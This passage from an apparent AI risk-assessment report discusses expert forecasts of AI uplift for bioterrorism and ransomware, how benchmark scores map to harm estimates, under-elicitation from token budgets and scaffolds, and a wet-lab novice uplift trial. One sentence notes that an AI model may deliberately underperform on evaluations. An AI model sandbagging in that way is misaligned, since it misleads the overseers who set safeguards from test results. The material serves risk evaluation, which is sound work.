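Some experts may revise their estimates for a worse reason, which is that they didn't think hard about a condition that seemed remote and looked for flaws in the test only after AI passed it. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from the reasoning in the example. If experts discount each evaluation as soon as an AI model passes it, a developer that has promised stronger safeguards at a certain level of estimated risk may never have to introduce them.

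A later survey suggests that the conditional estimate did not simply become the current one. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked about a slightly broader outcome, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages. The median was still 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent among those who answered again after a laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 AI models. Because the panel was different, the survey cannot show that any expert in the first study failed to update. Some members of the new panel may also have known little about the troubleshooting test.

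The answers also varied widely. A quarter of the panel gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A fivefold rise in the median is small compared with that spread, and a slightly different panel could easily have had a different median.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the risk given hypothetical results of a future trial. The median forecast was 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded at the laboratory tasks, compared with 5 per cent without it, and 1.3 per cent if half of those with AI succeeded. Experts would find it harder to dismiss such a result once it occurred, because the trial measures people doing laboratory work. They could still object that the tasks were easier than making a dangerous virus.

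The obvious test is to ask the original experts again. TIME reported in July 2025 that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to do this, to see whether their estimates had risen as much as they had said they would. Until a panel that knows the result has given new estimates, a developer could reasonably use the conditional estimate provisionally, since the experts gave it before they knew what would follow from it. The new estimates should then replace it, but the experts should explain what they have learned beyond the original condition.

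Organisers can avoid part of the problem by testing the best available AI models before they write the questions. They can also ask each expert what it would mean if AI passed the test this year, and what it would mean if it passed in 2030. An expert who would be much less worried by a pass this year than by one in 2030 then has to say so before anyone knows the result.

Questions are easier to repeat when the forecasters are AI models instead of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a group of leading AI models forecast the probability of several kinds of catastrophe every week, which keeps the estimates from going out of date unnoticed. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute notes that the best AI models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench,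 a forecasting benchmark. But accuracy on questions whose answers soon become known is limited evidence of accuracy on catastrophes that may happen once in several hundred years.

### A step-by-step estimate of bioterrorism risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) used the other method to estimate the risk of a similar catastrophe, an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The estimate covers only attacks by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves the most room for AI to help them. The total risk from biological misuse would be higher because it includes other attackers.

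The condition is that AI enables an additional 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise influenza in a randomised trial, and that it also helps to produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups and gives the following central values, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them.

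| Node | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Number per million who would try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

An attack by any group has a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic. An epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90 per cent range from 100,000 to 10 million.

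For science graduates, the trial measures almost exactly what the node represents, so no expert has to translate a test score into practical ability. An additional 10 per cent can make the virus, which raises the share from 1 to 11 per cent. Righetti still had to judge how much the same AI model would help the other two groups and whether more people would try. The third row stays the same even though the condition includes help with planning. Instead, the number of attempts doubles for everyone except the biologists.

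Another puzzle is that the third row may be mislabelled. With the row as labelled, the rounded inputs give an annual probability of about 0.17 per cent without AI and 2.4 per cent with it. If the row instead holds the shares who would get through, the inputs give 0.17 and 1.4 per cent, which is closer to Righetti's own results of 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. That reading also seems more natural, since a trained biologist should find it easier than other people to avoid suspicion. Neither calculation matches exactly, presumably because the inputs are rounded and Righetti simulated a range of values for each.

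On the second reading, science graduates make about 0.002 attempts a year that nobody stops:

20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 per million

With AI, the figure for graduates is about 0.044, which is 22 times as high, because eleven times as many graduates are able to make a virus and twice the share of those would try. The figure for biologists only doubles, from 0.006 to 0.012. Graduates go from less than a quarter of the attempts to almost two thirds. They are also the largest group in the AI scenario on the first reading. A developer could conclude that keeping the AI model's help from people without specialist training matters most, which they could not have learned from a rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

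In Righetti's results, expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million each, and notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped attackers identify dangerous new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000.

The estimated annual probability of an epidemic ranges from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI, and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median probability was 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it, and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

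### What a fixed product leaves out

Righetti's risk model and the ransomware model both multiply quantities that stay fixed at the experts' estimates. They therefore leave out how criminals respond to profit and how companies and governments respond to losses. Attackers may also have used up the easiest targets, and the same AI models can help companies find flaws in their own software. People who favour direct questions argue that experts can account for all this when they estimate the total harm, and that these considerations may matter more than the precise value of any node.

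An invented example shows how much the reactions could matter. Suppose an AI model doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. Attackers then launch attacks in proportion to their chance of success. Defenders respond to their losses, and would halve the chance of success if annual harm rose to four times its old level. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value before the AI model arrived.

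| Who reacts | Chance of success | Number of attacks | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Attackers only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Defenders only | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

A fixed product gives the first row. It happens to be right when both sides react as assumed here, because their reactions cancel out, but it would be wrong by a factor of two if defenders reacted slowly.

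The example also shows how agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the total. Suppose two experts agree that the AI model doubles the chance of success against today's defences. One expects a rush of new attackers and would put annual harm at four times its old level. The other expects defenders to adapt and would put it at 1.6 times. If the organisers ask only about the chance of success and then multiply, they settle this disagreement themselves through their choice of formula, and report a doubling on which the experts seem to agree.

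Advocates of narrow questions reply that experts may give different totals only because they pictured different attackers, victims or years. The pilot showed that this can happen with narrow questions too, but a direct question leaves more room for it. Once everyone is considering the same scenario, any remaining spread is more likely to reflect real differences of opinion. One could argue that different interpretations are useful, because averaging over them also averages over assumptions that nobody can check. SaferAI has not tested this idea, and it seems weak where an expert has misread the question.

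Organisers could also build the reactions into the risk model. For instance, they could use a copula, a mathematical function that links the distributions of several quantities, to make the number of attacks rise with the damage per attack. But somebody has to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates could make the total less accurate. A fixed product also relies on an estimate, because it assumes that every link has a strength of zero.

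The nuclear industry is the usual precedent for the step-by-step approach. In 1975, the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety in the United States found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed through such minor events. This is good evidence that breaking a risk into parts can reveal something experts had overlooked. The comparison with crime is weaker in one respect, because crime, unlike equipment failure, can become more frequent when it becomes more profitable.

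### Whether smaller questions give better estimates

Experts in SaferAI's workshops said that narrower questions were easier to reason about. *Uncertain Judgments*, a standard textbook on probability elicitation, cites three experimental studies published between 1988 and 1996 as evidence that estimating the parts gives better results than estimating only the total. These studies predate language models by decades, and they are more relevant to the quality of the individual estimates than to the formula that combines them. Even if the estimate for every node is good, the total will be wrong if the product leaves out something important.

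Multiplication also compounds errors. Suppose each of six nodes is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power of √6). If all the errors go the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of 64. Decomposition therefore helps if experts know the parts much better than the whole and their errors don't all go the same way. Experts probably know the number of science graduates in the world better than they know the final risk, but it's less clear that they have a better idea of how many would try to make a virus in a given year, which Righetti puts at 0.03 per million.

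The two biological estimates offer a rough comparison of the methods.

| Source | Method | Without the AI condition | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, troubleshooting test | Direct | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, half of non-experts can make influenza | Direct | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| Righetti | Step by step | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7.0 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Own estimates of the nodes and overall | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.0 |

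The ratios are close given how uncertain everyone was, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti was also an author of the direct study, and drew on a forecasting survey when choosing values for the nodes. The two studies assumed different AI abilities and covered different epidemics, since the direct question was not limited to lone attackers. The difference in death tolls matters less, because about 95 per cent of the epidemics in Righetti's estimate would kill more than 100,000 people. Neither method has been checked against an outcome, so both could be wrong by a similar amount.

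### Asking both questions

SaferAI would like to ask the same experts to estimate both the nodes and the total, then use the direct answers to calibrate the detailed risk model and find out where it is unrealistic. It has not yet done so, mainly because involving cybersecurity experts takes time and money. But asking one more question, about the total, at each of the five anchors would add little work. In the ransomware study, it would have raised the number of estimates per expert from 50 to 55.

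An expert who has just estimated ten nodes may roughly multiply them and report the result as a direct answer. The two methods will then agree because one answer was derived from the other. It is safer to ask for the probability of the final harm first. That answer may then influence the node estimates, so the organisers could give half of the panel the questions in the opposite order and compare the halves.

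They can then calculate the total implied by each expert's nodes and show it to that expert next to the direct answer. Suppose the nodes imply $150 million of annual harm and the direct answer was $400 million. If the expert expected success to attract new criminals, the risk model needs a link between profit and the number of groups. If the expert was also picturing attacks on large companies, the direct question was unclear, and the expert should answer it again for small ones. If the expert can't explain the gap, at least one of the two answers deserves less confidence.

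Adjusting the nodes until they match the direct answer would discard this information and assume that the direct answer is better, which nobody has shown. If the gap remains after discussion, the organisers can publish both figures and the expert's reasons for the difference. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model would then know whether its decision depends on the method. In the example, a limit of $100 million would rule out the release on either figure, while a limit of $250 million would permit it only if the developer used the figure from the nodes.

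## Placing a real AI model on the scale

The experts' estimates apply to hypothetical AI models, whether organisers ask about nodes or directly about the final harm. In the cyber study, each hypothetical model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails harder ones. To use the estimates for a real AI model, somebody has to decide which hypothetical model it most resembles. That decision requires a conversion rule, because real AI models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, and developers often publish only an overall percentage. In an appendix to their cyber report, Murray and colleagues work through one rule for BountyBench and three for Cybench.

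### Converting a list of solved tasks

The BountyBench rule starts from the tasks that the AI model solved. The best system with published results was OpenAI's o3 running in Codex, a scaffold for programming. It solved five Detect tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the researchers' difficulty ranking of 47 tasks. Murray and colleagues add up these positions, which gives 113. They then find the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that:

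1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120

Murray and colleagues therefore treat task 14 as the hardest task o3 can solve. The last step is to move down to the nearest anchor. Task 14 was an anchor for the simulated experts, but the human experts had only five anchors, at positions 3, 16, 31, 42 and 47 according to a table in the report. Murray and colleagues chose the second of these, a flaw in the chat application LibreChat, but gave its position as 13, not 16, in the worked example. If the table is right, they should have moved o3 down to position 3, the easiest anchor.

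Adding up positions gives credit for hard tasks, but it hides which tasks the AI model solved. An AI model that solved only the hardest task would get 47 points and land at task 9, the same place as one that solved only the nine easiest. Placing o3 at task 14 implies that it can solve all of the 14 easiest tasks, but it solved only two of them. The placement also implies that o3 usually fails at harder tasks, which is true, but o3 did solve three of them. Two of those three involve flaws that let an outsider run code on the victim's machine, which is relevant to an expert estimating the chance of gaining entry.

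Other rules are just as easy to defend. Cybench's leaderboard, for example, lists the First Solve Time of the hardest task each AI model has solved. The table applies three rules to o3's five tasks, using the anchor positions from the report's table.

| Rule | Position of o3 | Anchor for the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks solved | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of positions | 14 | 3 |
| Hardest task solved | 41 | 31 |

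The hardest task solved may reflect one lucky attempt, and the number of tasks solved doesn't account for their difficulty. Showing the experts o3's successes and failures and asking for an estimate would be more faithful. But the organisers would then need a new panel for every AI model, which a fixed score-to-harm mapping is meant to avoid.

Murray and colleagues point out two further errors, in opposite directions. The o3 results count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, whereas the experts were asked about an AI model that succeeds more than nine times in ten. The leaderboard also lacked newer AI models, so the placement probably understates what the best AI of late 2025 could do.

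### Converting a percentage

For Cybench, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's published results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 55 per cent on 37 tasks, which means it solved about 20. Anthropic had left out the other tasks because of problems with its testing infrastructure. The benchmark's software contains 42 tasks, so Murray and colleagues assumed that the model would have failed the missing five, which lowers its score to 20 out of 42, or 48 per cent. They also assumed that the 20 tasks it solved were the easiest. The hardest of these has a First Solve Time of 45 minutes.

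The human experts had not given estimates for that task. The nearest tasks they had given estimates for were the 11th, which took the fastest team only 11 minutes, and the 24th. Claude Sonnet 4.5's place on the experts' scale also depends partly on five tasks that nobody ran. If it had solved all five, its total of 25 would have put it past the 24th task.

The other two rules use success rates broken down by task difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 99 per cent of the time on tasks with a First Solve Time below 21 minutes, 50 per cent of the time on those from 21 to 90 minutes, and 14 per cent of the time on longer ones. One rule counts only the easy group, because the AI model solves those tasks consistently. The other also counts the easier half of the middle group, which again gives the 45-minute task.

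For the human experts, all three rules end at the 11-minute anchor, so Murray and colleagues describe the results as almost perfectly consistent. The agreement comes mostly from the wide gap between anchors, since any position from 11 to 23 minutes would end at 11. For the simulated experts, who had an extra anchor at 43 minutes, two of the rules end at 43 minutes and one at 11.

The rule that counts only the easy group fits the experts' question best. A success rate of 50 per cent in the middle group could mean that the AI model always solves half the tasks, or that it solves each one half the time. In the second case it solves none of them reliably, so placing it at the 45-minute task rates it too high.

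The study also combines results from different models to represent the AI of 2025, taking the BountyBench level from o3 and the Cybench level from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its estimate of harm therefore doesn't describe any single AI model that criminals could have used.

### Under-elicitation

All these rules take the published result as given, but that result depends on the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget as well as on the AI model. Evaluators call a result under-elicited if the model could have scored higher with a better scaffold, more attempts or a larger computing budget.

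Two sets of tests from 2024 show how much the testing setup can affect the estimate. Using Cybench's own scaffold, Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested solved no task with a First Solve Time above 11 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a custom scaffold, and its five models, at least three of which were also in the first set, solved tasks with times of up to 32 minutes, according to Murray and colleagues. Linear interpolation between the pilot's averages gives a criminal group a 29 per cent chance of deploying malware at the first ceiling and a 33 per cent chance at the second. Compared with the baseline of 25 per cent, the estimated uplift roughly doubles, from about 4 to about 8 percentage points.

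Evaluators usually limit an AI model's computing budget by counting tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, reports that about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. To show how a small budget can hide a model's ability, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling.

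AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a change in time horizon. An AI model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. At the frontier in 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first.

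The effect is not universal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared the inference budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. The table gives the average gains across six AI models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
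| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Two of the gains are small because evaluators already use large budgets for the software benchmarks. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even with a budget hundreds of times larger. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an AI model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking allows such checks, so evaluators of cyber risk have more reason than most to worry about small budgets.

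The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared its own simple scaffolds with the specialised ones that developers sell to programmers. It found no significant difference in time horizon for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 (METR, 2026). Quadrupling the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in its specialised scaffold also barely changed the result. By contrast, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in data from a public leaderboard that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of AI model. Both findings could be true if a poor scaffold greatly lowers performance but two competent ones perform about equally. A test with a competent scaffold may then need little correction for the scaffold, though it could still need a large one for the budget.

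Extra attempts can also move an AI model up the scale. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks, or about 28 of 37, with ten attempts at each. That would take it past the human experts' anchor at position 24. Whether an attacker can use ten attempts depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes settings where an attacker can start afresh after each failure, such as analysing a copy of a program offline, from those where failures have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks the account.

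Attackers may also improve the AI model itself if they can download it. Wei and colleagues limited imagined attackers to eight hours on one advanced chip. Even without outside help, they could raise an AI system's success rate on a fairly easy hacking benchmark by more than 40 per cent of its original value. Developers also keep training their AI models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. An earlier version under the same name had not completed both.

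An AI model may also underperform deliberately, and a larger budget would not necessarily correct for that.

Some evaluators have good reasons to accept under-elicitation. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over the years. Without the limit, recent AI models also succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI says the resulting horizons understate what the models can do. With the limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. This is not directly comparable with its 45-minute placement on Cybench, because the tasks and the required reliability differ, and because First Solve Time is the fastest team's time rather than a typical expert's. A risk modeller who treated the two figures as equivalent could place the same model at two very different levels.

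A fixed token limit also understates how fast horizons are growing. For AI models released in the year before AISI's analysis, estimated horizons grew about 60 per cent faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A correction based on last year's models would therefore be too small for this year's.

### Whose performance counts

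The statement "The AI model can solve this task" is incomplete unless we know who is using the model. The user could be the evaluator, a typical attacker or the best attacker, and the expert has to make a different judgment in each case.

| Whose performance | Suitable test | What the expert still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's | A standard scaffold and a fixed budget | Whether attackers would get more or less out of the AI model, and how well the skill carries over to real attacks |
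| A typical attacker's | The tools and budgets that such attackers have | How well the skill carries over |
| The best attacker's | The strongest scaffold, a large budget and further training | How well the skill carries over, and how many attackers reach this level |

Murray and colleagues' wording fits a test of the best attacker's performance, because it allows any use of the AI model and leaves the experts to average over attackers' skill. If the organisers use a weak test to place an AI model on the scale, they count poor use of the model twice. The score is low because the evaluator used the model badly, and the expert's estimate at that score is low partly because criminals would use it badly too.

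McFadyen and colleagues also distinguish results at high budgets, which show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, from results at low budgets, which show what is within reach of everyone else. But even a high budget may be cheap compared with the proceeds of a profitable crime. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that an attempt at a simulated corporate network using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. In the ransomware baseline, an attempted attack brings in about $10,600 on average (6.4 per cent of $165,000). A criminal group could pay for many such runs per victim, so a limit of a few million tokens is a poor guide to what it can afford.

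Attackers can buy tokens more easily than skill, but the best attacker's performance today may become typical once somebody shares a good scaffold. A developer that releases an AI model for download cannot withdraw it, so it has more reason to plan for that performance than a developer that can still cut off access.

### Treating capability as uncertain

Since a test result doesn't settle what an AI model can do, risk modellers can spread their belief over several levels of capability and average the harm:

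P(harm | test result) = Σ P(harm | capability c) × P(c | test result)

The symbol Σ means that one adds up the products for every level c. Suppose the published score places an AI model at an anchor where experts put the chance of harm at 30 per cent. At the next two anchors they put it at 40 and 60 per cent. The modellers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the score is accurate, a 30 per cent chance that the AI model really belongs one anchor higher, and a 20 per cent chance that it belongs two anchors higher. Then

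0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 39%

Taking the score at face value would give 30 per cent. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards above 35 per cent could go ahead without them under the face-value figure, but not under the average.

The formula assumes that the test result gives no further information about harm once we know the AI model's true capability. This assumption is reasonable if capability means performance under the conditions the experts had in mind, but it fails if, for example, the result itself prompts attackers to adopt the model.

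The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are difficult to set. One way is to estimate how often an AI model at each level would produce the observed result in this kind of test. For example, a model whose true level is the lowest of the three anchors might stop there in 75 per cent of tests and do worse in the rest. Models one and two anchors higher might also stop at the lowest anchor, in 45 and 30 per cent of tests respectively, because the budget is small. If the three levels seemed equally likely beforehand, their weights are proportional to 75, 45 and 30, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Evaluators can estimate these rates by testing older models with both small and large budgets, then allowing for newer models' tendency to gain more from a larger budget.

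If the evaluators raise the testing budget and the score stays the same, the higher capability levels become less likely. Suppose the two higher levels would now produce this result in only 15 and 5 per cent of tests. The weights become about 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05, and the chance of harm falls from 39 to 33 per cent. Averaging over capability gives the developer a better incentive than reading scores at face value, which makes an AI model look safer when the test is careless. With averaging, a careless test leaves more weight on the higher levels, so the developer can lower its estimated risk by testing thoroughly.

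Some probability may also belong below the published score. The BountyBench results counted the best of three attempts, and errors in analysis can inflate a result. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its time horizon estimates for recent AI models, and some estimates fell by up to 20 per cent. Chance also affects results, especially when a test has few hard tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50 per cent time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ranges like these can supply a starting distribution, but they describe performance in METR's set-up, and a larger budget or a better scaffold could shift the whole range.

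In a full risk model, the averaging should again come last, after the modellers have calculated the harm at each level.

The same weights can also describe differences between attackers, with half of them getting the lowest level of performance out of the AI model and a fifth getting the highest. The average is again 39 per cent, but the risk is different. If the modellers are unsure about the AI model, there is a 20 per cent chance that every attacker has a tool with a 60 per cent success rate, whereas if the attackers differ, a fifth of them certainly have one. The first situation could break a limit on the chance of an unusually bad year that the second would meet, so the modellers have to keep the two kinds of weights separate.

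### What an evaluation report must disclose

People outside the developer can't choose sensible weights from a single percentage. AISI asks evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can distinguish a weak AI model from a restrictive test. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report the score at a range of budgets. METR (2026) considers one score enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but readers can check this only if they see results at more than one budget. The worked conversions add several more items to report.

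| Item to disclose | Why the placement depends on it |
|---|---|
| Successes and attempts for each task | Shows which tasks the AI model solves reliably, and lets readers apply other conversion rules |
| Tasks left out, with reasons | Five missing Cybench tasks could have moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 up an anchor |
| Exact version, and any refusals during the test | A later version may be stronger, and a refusal can look like inability |
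| Scaffold, tools and prompts | A poor scaffold can hide ability |
| All limits on computing, with scores at several budgets | A score that is still rising is only a lower bound |
| Feedback after a wrong answer | Knowing that an answer is wrong helps the AI model to keep searching |
| Attempts to improve performance, including further training | Shows how hard the evaluators looked for a higher score |
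| Range of uncertainty and how the evaluators calculated it | Supplies the starting point for the weights |

Repeated attempts can help AI models much more when the models get feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues let models answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly, scores rose by 25 points if they told the models whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points if they did not. An attacker often gets such feedback just by trying an exploit, because a working one gives access.

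Outside evaluators can't supply all of this themselves. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about the AI model's training and capability elicitation. If such statements are wrong, the weights will be wrong too, even if the evaluator ran its own tests carefully.

Cost is a weaker excuse for leaving out the larger budgets. AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost about $2,000.

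## Whether experts can judge real-world uplift from test scores

Careful testing can place an AI model correctly on the scale, but experts still have to supply the probability of harm at that point. A good expert would rank AI models correctly by how much they help attackers. The expert's probabilities would match how often events happen, so that events given a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five. When a model's score rises, the expert would raise the estimate by the right amount.

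An expert can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. In the invented example below, the second column gives the share of attackers who actually succeed with each of three AI models.

| Benchmark score | True success rate | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| 40% | 15% | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 15% | 60% |

Expert A ranks the AI models correctly and gets the proportions between them right, but every figure is three times too high. A risk modeller could use A's answers to conclude that attackers succeed twice as often with the best AI model as with the weakest, but not to check whether the risk exceeds a limit set in deaths or dollars. Expert B's average is right, but B would never notice that a new AI model was more dangerous. Expert C starts at the right figure, then raises it too much each time the AI models improve.

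Catastrophes are too rare to show which of these experts are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. The chance of a century without such an epidemic is 74 per cent if the lower figure is right and 22 per cent if the higher one is, so even a century without one would favour the lower figure by only about 3.4 to 1. By then, the AI models the forecasters had in mind would be long out of date.

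Controlled uplift trials give results within months. They test the nodes that concern ability, such as the share of people who can make a virus in a laboratory. A trial can't show how many people would want to make one, whether the police would stop them, or how far the disease would spread.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,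 without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The organisers stated only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

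The five tasks together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
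| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the team had registered in advance. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

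The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63 per cent of those without, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the estimated ratio for a typical task was 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this analysis after the main one, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it still makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 AI models.

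### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their panel of 77 forecasters to predict the two success rates for the core tasks. The table shows the median predictions, and the last column shows the ratio of the two medians.

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
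| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, especially the novices with AI. For the AI group, the superforecasters' median forecast was about three times the actual rate, the 30 biosecurity experts' about five times, and the virologists' nearly eight times. Chance is unlikely to explain even the superforecasters' error. If the true rate had been 16 per cent, as they forecast, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes less than once in 200 trials.

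The trial is much weaker evidence against the forecasts of AI's effect. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, which is well inside the confidence interval. The virologists were the furthest from the actual success rates, but their ratio of 1.3 is the closest to the observed ratio and is also close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. They seem to have greatly overestimated novices, with or without AI, but to have been fairly cautious about AI's effect. Whether superforecasters or virologists make better panellists may therefore depend on whether the risk model needs a success rate or a multiplier on a known baseline.

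These findings are tentative because there were so few virologists. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups, although the ranking held in more than three quarters of the simulated panels drawn from their data. They also scored each person on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

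Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although they write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered theirs.

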